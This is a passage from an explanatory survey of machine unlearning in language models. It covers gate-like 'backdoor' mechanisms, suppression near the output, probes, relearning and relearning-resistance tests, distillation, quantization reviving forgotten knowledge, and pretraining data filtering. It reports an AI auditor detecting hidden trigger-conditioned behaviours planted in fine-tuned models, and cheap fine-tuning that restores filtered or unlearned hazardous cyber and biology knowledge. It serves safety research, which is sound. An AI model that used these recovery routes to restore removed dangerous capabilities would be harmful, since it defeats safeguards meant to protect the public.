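Some methods had created a gate that disrupts the model's later calculations when the text is about cybersecurity. The researchers call this "backdoor"-like, a backdoor being a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way.

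Other researchers had already suspected something similar. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposed that leading unlearning methods add a "context-dependent inhibitor mechanism". *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes RMU as mostly flooding the running list with "junk" when the text is hazardous, which makes RMU a gate. Removing the junk restored much of the dangerous knowledge but not all of it, so RMU also seems to do some deeper damage. A gate would also explain why Pan and Wang's RMU model did so badly on general questions after the conversation touched on the forgotten subject.

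Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning) instead suppress the correct answer in layers near the output, after it seems to have formed about halfway through the model. The suppression comes from a set of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. Unlearning made them 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times with TAR. Because these neurons are involved in every subject, this may be one reason gradient ascent and NPO so often damage a model's general abilities.

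### Undoing a small part of the change

Each model has about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. This probably unblocked answers stored elsewhere rather than copying them in from the original model, because a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold the answers to many different questions.

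The results for two other methods, K-FADE and CUT (the forerunner of RMU), are harder to explain away. In models unlearned with either method, internal signals shifted in a common direction when the models read cybersecurity questions. Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, and the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. Removing a direction adds no facts about cybersecurity, so the weights must still have held most of what came back. This is not very surprising for CUT, because its training deliberately pushes one layer's output in a chosen direction. A shift that appears on cybersecurity text seems to come from a gate, although 新智元 doesn't assign either method to a group.

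The other nine of the 23 models did not rank the correct answer first on most of the questions they had once answered correctly. Some of these models may have lost the facts, but a gate that disrupts the calculation before the answer forms would give the same result, as would general damage that left a model unable to rank any answers sensibly. The K-FADE and CUT models started below 50 per cent, so they would be among the nine if both sets of figures refer to the same questions. Most of their answers came back. The nine models did better on a harder test than choosing letters, but that test still measured only outputs.

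### The two mechanisms written as code

A gate resembles HOLIDAY_SALE when the program reads the flag as it runs, except that the value comes from the prompt:

```c
if (about_hacking(prompt))
    scramble(notes);
reply = work_out(prompt, notes);
```

A compiler would have to keep all three lines, because the flag's entry is "may vary" and `work_out` runs for every prompt anyway. The answer can come back if someone finds a prompt about hacking that doesn't trigger the gate, or changes the weights so that the gate stops working.

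Suppression near the output is closer to this:

```c
reply = work_out(prompt);
reply = "I don't know";
print(reply);
```

The second line overwrites the result of the first before anything uses it. If `work_out` does nothing else, such as saving a file, a compiler would delete the call as dead code. Unlearning leaves the corresponding calculation in place. The forget terms of gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the model's output, so once a change near the end of the model has lowered them, little in training pushes the model to remove the earlier calculation.

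The match isn't exact, because the second line of the program completely overwrites the first answer. In most of the 23 models, the correct answer still affected the output probabilities enough to rank first among the four answers, so a compiler could not treat it as unused.

A runtime flag can also keep a behaviour from appearing in any test. In another part of the study, an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 58 models that had each been fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour. One of them brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but an auditor with readings from the model's neurons identified it in all three attempts.

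Across all 58 models, the auditor was right 40 per cent of the time when it had only their outputs. Its accuracy rose to 61 per cent when it could also push a model along the main direction in which fine-tuning had changed it, and to 75 per cent when it had the neuron readings as well. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal behaviour that no prompt has triggered, but a quarter of the audits were still wrong, so the method is far from a sound analysis.

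### Why there is no single block to cut

If unlearning leaves the facts in place, a developer might try to find and delete the neurons that hold a fact. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), shows why this is difficult. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to get rid of the fact. The probability of the correct answer fell gradually as they removed more, so no single neuron turned a fact on or off.

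Deleting even a few hundred of a model's hundreds of thousands of neurons can affect more than the target capability, because those neurons also have other uses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron helps produce the word "John" in answers to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to weaken the model's knowledge of password cracking would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

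Shone and Dunlap found that in about 99 per cent or more of the cases they sampled, a neuron was not adding two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron does one job that many facts depend on. It is like a small function that many parts of a program call, which a compiler can delete only when nothing calls it any more.

After a fact is removed, a model may still give a related answer. When Shone and Dunlap also intervened on neurons that help a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A test that checked only for García Márquez would record the fact as forgotten, even though the model still had enough related knowledge to make a good guess.

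### Information that the output doesn't show

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), who earlier asked unlearned models the same question 128 times, have since looked at what such models hold internally. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* starts with a mathematical argument about the final step of a language model. That step multiplies the last hidden list of numbers, $R$, by a table of weights $W$ and adds a constant for each token. This gives every token a score, which the model turns into a probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With just two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and so would scores of 7 and 6.

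A change in $R$ that raises every score equally therefore has no effect on the output. Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the prompt and any reply so far, and $Z$ the next token. Suppose that $R$ varies with $S$ along some direction, and that a step of length 1 in that direction changes all the scores by the same amount, give or take $\varepsilon$. The theorem then gives two bounds:

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

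Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a given answer, $\mu_S$ is the average position of $R$ along the direction. $\mathrm{Var}$ and $N$ are two measures of how widely that average varies between answers, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random fluctuation around it. Only the bound on the output contains $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about $S$ beyond what the prompt does, however much $R$ contains. The information in $R$ would then be truly unused, like a value that a program stores and never reads.

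The theorem covers a single step of text generation and rests on strong assumptions. Both the fluctuation and the rest of $R$'s variation must be independent of the prompt and the answer, and the fluctuation must follow a bell curve. In an ordinary model the prompt determines $R$ completely, so the fluctuation can exist only if something adds noise. The bound on $R$ also requires answers that vary continuously, so it guarantees nothing when there are four fixed options, because $N$ is then zero.

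Even without the theorem, we can show that a model can contain information that has no effect on its output. If $W$ has a zero for every token in one position, the number $R$ holds there doesn't affect the final step. Only experiments can show whether unlearning produces such models.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, which replaces the model's final step and tries to read answers from that layer's numbers. They trained the probes on part of the forget set and tested them on questions from the rest. One question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. A version of Llama2-7b unlearned with NPO answered 2004, and one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but in both models, probes a few layers before the output gave 2005. RMU had held up well against simpler probes that only chose between options,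 but these probes, which write out an answer, revealed severe leakage in RMU models too.

Some of what a probe finds may come from the probe itself. A probe that fully replaces the final step of Llama2-7b has about 131 million weights, enough to learn what sort of answer the forget set usually contains. Testing on separate questions stops a probe from scoring well just by repeating memorised answers. A fairer measure of what the model retains would be how much better the probe scores than the same kind of probe on a model that was never trained on the material.

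Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS, trains a model during unlearning to keep probes at several layers from recovering the answers. On the stag party question, the probe of the PARS model produced a wrong answer, "2 Silicon Valley techies". This is better evidence of removal than a wrong answer at the output alone, though a different kind of probe might still recover the right one.

### Whether the remaining knowledge is usable

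Traces of unlearned knowledge left inside a model may be of little use to an attacker. Picking the answer 443 from four options is easier than producing it without seeing the options, and a real attack would need many correct steps in a row.

An attacker can try to undo the suppression in an open-weight model, and the K-FADE and CUT results suggest that this sometimes takes only a small change. But those results concern how the models rank ready-made answers, and don't show that the models could again carry out a hacking task. Whether the traces are usable hardly matters to someone who needs the material to be absent from the weights.

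The 23 models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may spread their knowledge more widely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while in the Granite family it rose only 1.4-fold. These counts are per token, not per fact, but they are a reason not to assume that 44 to 273 neurons would be enough in a much larger model.

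## Retraining unlearned models to see what comes back

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune the model to undo the suppression of an answer, without finding the neurons responsible. Researchers do this in a relearning test, which measures how quickly and how fully a removed capability returns.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so Marosi and Antal compared their results with small models that had never learned the skill. Deeb and Roger devised a test that doesn't need such a model.

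### Train on some facts, ask about others

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. A tester then retrains the model on the first fact and asks about the second. The model can't work out the date of an arcade game from Spanish history. If it gives the right answer for many such dates that weren't in the retraining, more than guessing would explain, those dates must still have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever kept the model from producing them.

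In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts to be unlearned into a larger set $T$ and a smaller set $V$. They unlearn both sets, fine-tune the model on $T$, and test it on $V$. They count a fact as fully removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, the weights should not depend on whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

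They tested Llama 3 8B on three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions from which they had removed near-duplicates. For each kind, $T$ had 628 questions and $V$ had 157. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 per cent. The unlearning used ordinary sentences and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at one format.

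They report the results as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

For all three methods and all three kinds of knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent. Because the questions have four options, pure guessing would give a rate of 38 per cent if the original model scored 65 per cent. Even so, 88 per cent means that most of the knowledge was still there.

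The need to protect other knowledge doesn't seem to explain why the forgotten years come back. When Deeb and Roger used RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, training on $T$ still brought back most of them.

### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

A fourth dataset gave a different result. It pairs invented names with random years of birth, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965". The model couldn't have known these, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. In an early version of the paper, the birth years came back after retraining, as the facts in the other three datasets had. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger discovered that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they corrected the dataset and reran the experiment, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but fell below 35 per cent for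 the other two methods.

A model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get about the same result. Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never learned them, and its best score on $V$ was 31.2 per cent, so its recovery rate would be at least 31 per cent.

The test can detect hidden birthdays in at least some cases. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored birthdays untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on $T$ quickly raised it to 83 per cent. So when the test found almost nothing after ordinary unlearning, the most likely explanation is that the unlearning had removed most of the information.

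Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. A date from the original training may have appeared in many documents, in different words and alongside related facts. The birthdays were also random, which could matter because nothing else the model knows depends on when Aidan Li was born. But the exact year of Pac-Man's release is also fairly isolated, and years like that came back. Mixing random birthdays into a model's original training text would help separate the two explanations.

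A model also learns about the invented authors in TOFU through fine-tuning, so tests that use these authors may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for something the model learned in its original training.

### Identical outputs, different weights

In terms of outputs, an unlearning method can hardly do better than to match a model that never had the capability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much that achieves. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

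$$D = \sum_z p_{\text{oracle}}(z)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(z)}{p_{\text{copy}}(z)}$$

where $z$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Lee and colleagues also trained a second copy of the oracle, starting from random weights. For both copies the divergence fell almost to zero.

They then fine-tuned the oracle and the two copies on Korean for 500 steps, at several training speeds. The copy that started as the bilingual model picked up Korean quickly. The copy that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The same happened when the models were trained to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division.

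A network with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $abx$. Let one copy have $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, and another $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both output 0 for every input. Now train each to output $x$, using the squared error at $x = 1$. A training step of size 0.04 changes $a$ as follows and leaves $b$ alone:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a + 0.04\,(1 - ab)\,b$$

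After one step, $a$ becomes 0.2 in the first copy, so the output is exactly $x$. In the second copy, $a$ becomes 0.004 and the output is $0.0004x$, still close to zero.

A compiler could replace both networks with `return 0`, because it treats programs with the same behaviour as interchangeable. That is safe as long as people only run the result. But fine-tuning edits the weights, and two models that agree on every input can differ after the same edit. The same is true of programs. The price function returns the same price with or without the unreachable discount line in its source file, but a programmer can restore the sale by changing HOLIDAY_SALE from 0 to 1 only if the line is still there. Otherwise, somebody has to write the discount again.

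### Copying the behaviour into new weights

Researchers call this kind of copying distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. A developer usually has no oracle to use as the teacher but does have an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues unlearned models by three methods, including RMU, and distilled each one into a student with random starting weights. The students relearned the capability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

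The student gets only the teacher's outputs. Programmers sometimes rewrite a program in a similar way, by watching what it does without reading its code. The original's dead code can't get into the rewrite because it has no observable effect. By the same reasoning, anything that does affect the teacher's outputs might reach the student. In 14 of the models that Shone and Dunlap examined, the output probabilities still ranked most of the correct answers first, and a student trained to copy those probabilities might learn some of the ranking.

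The result also depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. The weakest teacher, an RMU model in the arithmetic experiment, kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplications and divisions right. Its student relearned more easily than the others.

The main drawback is cost, since the student has to learn everything else from scratch. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

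$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. A larger $\alpha$ leaves less of the old weights, so the model needs more training to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest settings, the resulting models were as resistant to relearning as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing them took 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. A developer also needs to label far less text, about 0.01 per cent of the training data.

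Those figures come from the small language and arithmetic models. When tested on WMDP with the larger Gemma-2-2B, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text to repair that model, only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original training.

### Answers that return when a model is compressed

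Suppressed knowledge can also come back when nobody is trying to restore it. Developers often quantize a model before release, which means rounding its weights to save memory. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes rounding to four bits as the standard final step. Four-bit rounding allows only 16 different values, and it cuts memory use to a quarter and running costs to between a half and a third.

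*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can undo unlearning. In one example, the model's retention of the forgotten knowledge rose back to about 89 per cent without retraining. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Rounding moves each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values, so if unlearning changed a weight by much less than the gap between them, the change often has no effect on the rounded weight.

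Suppose compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, between −0.8 and 0.7, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.41 to 0.43. Both round to 0.4, so the change disappears. If weights are spread evenly between the rounded values, rounding erases 80 per cent of changes this size. Unlearning mostly makes small changes, so the compressed unlearned model can end up very close to a compressed copy of the original.

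Quantization may change a model's behaviour slightly, unlike a compiler's optimisations, which preserve what a program does. A developer who tests the full-precision model and then releases the quantized one has not tested the model they released.

The effect varies in size. *Forgetting That Sticks* found that forgotten knowledge returned after every gradient-based method it tested, but with gaps of only 0.06 to 0.07. It remedies this by concentrating the unlearning in fewer weights, so that each change is too large to round away. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reduces the recovery, and another method, *KUDA* (2026), produces forgetting that largely survives 4-bit and 8-bit rounding. But a large change survives rounding whether it removes knowledge or just suppresses it, so passing this test is not evidence of removal.

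### Unlearning in less common directions

Two groups have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse by changing which directions in the model's activations it targets. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads, and on the forget set they vary more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation carry broad content that also appears in harmless text, such as the word "virus" or even "the", while those with less variation carry details specific to the forget set. Both groups found that the usual methods mainly alter the high-variation directions, and that relearning mainly restores them.

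In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) filter the most prominent directions out of each unlearning update. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The targets were two WMDP subjects, facts about famous people, and the tendencies to give abusive answers and to flatter the user. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for up to ten passes through a separate set of forgotten examples and recorded the worst result on examples the model had not seen.

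In all 15 combinations of model and target, RepSelect lowered the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. These ratios are large partly because the other methods had so little effect. For Llama on the biology questions, the average probability per token after relearning was 16.8 per cent in the original model, 14.8 per cent with NPO and 3.8 per cent with RepSelect. Each method was allowed to change the model's predictions on ordinary text only slightly, but even with looser limits the probability stayed above 11 per cent with the other methods. Four-bit rounding did not measurably bring back the forgotten answers. RepSelect had a much weaker effect on abusive answers, lowering their probability per token to only 13 per cent below the original model's, although such reductions add up over a long reply.

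Sondej and colleagues offer this as evidence that unlearning a finished model can be made robust, which Lee and colleagues had put in doubt. But their baseline is the original model, and nobody knows what probability a Llama that had never read the material would give the same answers. The remaining 3.8 per cent might therefore be leftover knowledge or guesswork.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, remove the high-variation directions from the unlearning loss instead. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). Their simplified theory predicts how much of the change in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is undone by $n$ steps of relearning:

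$$\text{share undone} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 n}$$

with $c$ a constant. If ten steps undo 90 per cent of the change in one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a thousand. Taken alone, the formula describes a delay, since the share approaches 1 for any direction given enough steps. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the training signal in low-variation directions largely averages out, so that even unlimited relearning would not reliably reverse the change.

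They used Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the model on 80 per cent of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows accuracy on the test facts before and after retraining. "MLP Breaking" is an existing unlearning method, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters common directions out of the updates.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
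| Original model, no retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU made little difference on its own, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Together they kept accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the MMLU score stayed within about 1.3 points of the original. The combination also did better in similar tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. None of these comparisons includes a model that was never trained on the material, though accuracy from guessing is a reasonable substitute when the facts are independent.

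Both results are much better than those of 2024, but the test may be less suited to these methods. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts may not bring out the others, even though all are still there. RepSelect and MCU deliberately act on details specific to particular examples, which might hide facts separately in this way, though neither group has shown that it does.

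### Similar wording and relearning

Forgotten facts can also return after training on harmless text that contains none of them. Earlier work attributed this to shared subject matter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that those experiments had trained on some texts for more steps than others. They repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for each text, from 4 to 30 depending on the benchmark, and recorded the best recovery at any step. In the Harry Potter experiment, which used Llama-2-7b and 30 steps, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the forgotten facts about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

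Their main experiment used a Llama-2-7b model that had been fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors and had then unlearned ten of them. The researchers tested whether further training would make it give those ten authors' full names again. Training it on other facts about the same authors did little. Training it on questions with the same wording, "What is the full name of the author born in...", but about different authors, brought the names back. When the model had unlearned the authors through 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts recovered no names, while training on the same wording recovered them after only a few updates.

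Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the name that follows it. Once retraining restored the phrase, the model produced the name again too. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names stayed forgotten after the same 50 steps of retraining, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

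They say that a model retrained without the invented authors would not recover the names, but their main results don't include such a model. This omission matters less than usual because a model is very unlikely to guess an invented full name exactly. The result also complicates the lesson of the birthday experiment, since facts taught by fine-tuning did come back here. Deeb and Roger had used reworded sentences for their unlearning, which may partly explain the difference.

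### When nothing comes back

If retraining restores facts that are independent of the retraining data, those facts were still in the weights, and the amount of training used is an upper limit on how much it takes to restore the capability. When the facts don't return, the tester has learned only that this training, on this data and for this many steps, failed to restore them. A different method might still restore them, even with less training.

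Retraining sometimes fails to recover a capability because the test is weak. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, including the one trained only on the retain set, so it couldn't show which unlearning methods had worked. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports image classifiers that withstood existing relearning tests but failed a new one. Deeb and Roger also tried a model designed to resist fine-tuning. After searching a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much as from the original model.

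A model may also fail to relearn because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the others regained very little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed.

Comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten data makes both successes and failures easier to interpret. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models unlearned by two methods were trained on five forgotten examples and reached 90 per cent accuracy sooner than the retrained models, which suggests that the unlearned models had kept something. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators, with one run per model. Every unlearned model regained less than the retrained one on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces, so the same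 method can look thorough on one dataset and superficial on another.

Deeb and Roger's test is also harder to apply to capabilities than to facts. To test whether a model has lost the ability to write code, a tester would have to divide programming into two parts such that learning one reveals nothing about the other. Such a division probably doesn't exist, because practice with loops also teaches syntax used in the rest of the language. The tester instead needs to compare the model with one that never learned the capability, as Marosi and Antal had for chess and Lee and colleagues had for Korean.

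## Models never trained on the material, and certificates that data was removed

Data filtering leaves a subject out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. The counterpart in programming is never writing the code. If nobody wrote a discount function for the shop's program, the compiler has no such function to prove unreachable.

Leaving a text out of the training data is less like leaving a function out of a program than it seems. Programmers write functions themselves, so they know which ones they left out. Developers of a language model choose the texts, but training determines the weights, so developers who know a text was left out still have to test what the model can do.

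### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some read everything, and others read a version from which a filter had removed texts about dangerous biology. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so the full filter works in two automatic stages:

1. A program searches each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. This clears more than 90 per cent.
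2. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted material. Documents above a set threshold are thrown out.

The second stage keeps harmless texts, such as ordinary biology lessons, from being removed. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, but each filtered version needs its own training run. Modular training tries to imitate filtering without these separate runs.

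O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP's biology questions and found that always picking the longest of the four options answers 46 per cent of them correctly. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the other three. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

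Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on general tests. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points, and filtering removed a third of that lead. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knew a lot.

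### Ten thousand steps for less than 100 dollars

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text.

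O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than the computing for ten thousand steps, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the filtering of the 6.9-billion-weight model would cost less than 100 dollars, provided that suitable text is available.

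Developers of open-weight biological models such as Evo 2 rely on data filtering to prevent misuse, as Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, studied filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact.

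Filtering the training data affected larger models more, because they learn more from the same data. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rank the mutations identically. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

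Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost about $47 to $79 for the largest model and less for smaller ones. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard at the sizes they tested.

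Missing knowledge may also explain less of the 6.9-billion-weight models' resistance than it seemed to. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) note in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that two sets of weights can compute the same function but learn at different speeds, like the two-weight networks that both output 0. When they accounted for this in tests on O'Brien and colleagues' models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. Their result covers particular runs with a limited number of steps, but it makes the 10,000 steps hard to interpret as a measure of missing knowledge.

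They also prove that filtering alone, however thorough, cannot guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, a model with a single weight, never trained on the withheld data, learns the withheld task perfectly in one training step, as the faster of those two-weight networks did.

If the filter misses nothing, a model trained on the filtered data meets the definition of "absent from the weights", because the definition uses such a model as its baseline. The model may still show the capability when prompted.

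### What a model can do without the data

Suppose a developer removes every document that contains the words "Sicilian Defence". Thousands of game records remain in which White opens with e4 and Black replies c5, which is the Sicilian, but which don't name the opening. The model will learn it from them.

Real filters have the same trouble with unwanted material in unexpected forms. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can learn a capability from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. A filter that removes whole documents discards a lot of useful text to catch these passages, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead.

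It's also hard to know how good a filter is before training a model on its output. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by language models. The best one scored 0.96 out of 1 but took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by an initial classifier that needed less compute. Models trained on the result showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained without any filter, and using the initial classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

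Even with a perfect filter, a model could work out some of the removed material for itself. If the developer also removed every game that begins with e4 and c5, a strong chess model might still find c5, because it's a good move. Marosi and Antal's chess models did something similar when they ranked sensible replies to check without having seen one. In the protein study, further training on non-viral data alone restored part of the lost ability on viral proteins, though the unfiltered model gained more from the same training.

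The effect of filtering depends on the subject. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models did worse mainly on those groups, so they had not been able to infer much about them from the data that remained. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in few documents. For general tendencies such as abusive language, they found that filtering did not consistently make models more resistant to fine-tuning.

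A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without a summary of the relevant paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, much as an interpreter can run a sorting program that its developers never included. Circuit breaking prevented this and also worked when combined with filtering, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

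A user who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little danger in that case. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies hosting a model could use this effect by keeping the sensitive material in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for approved users. But the result refutes the claim that the capability is unreachable, because a prompt containing the passage is a valid input.

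### Exact and certified unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, but many requests to remove data come afterwards. A developer can unlearn data exactly by retraining the model from scratch without it. To reduce the compute this takes, the developer can split the data into, say, ten parts before training, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. If someone withdraws a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth of the compute. But each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make the combined answers worse.

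Certified unlearning accepts a small difference and proves a limit on it. Let $\Theta'$ again be the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ a model produced from the retain set alone, both of which vary by chance. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give the usual definition, which requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

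and that the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, unlearning is exact.

Suppose an examiner has a test that labels some models "trained on Anna's records", and let $S$ be the set of models that would get this label. The test wrongly labels 10 per cent of models that never saw the records. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.001, it can label at most 11.15 per cent of the unlearned models, which is 10 per cent times $e^{0.1}$ (about 1.105), plus $\delta$. The examiner learns almost nothing from any such test. If $\varepsilon$ is 5, the multiplier is about 148. A test that labels only 0.5 per cent of the models that never saw the records could then label 74 per cent of the unlearned ones, which would be strong evidence that something of Anna's records remains.

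### Why most of the proofs need a bowl

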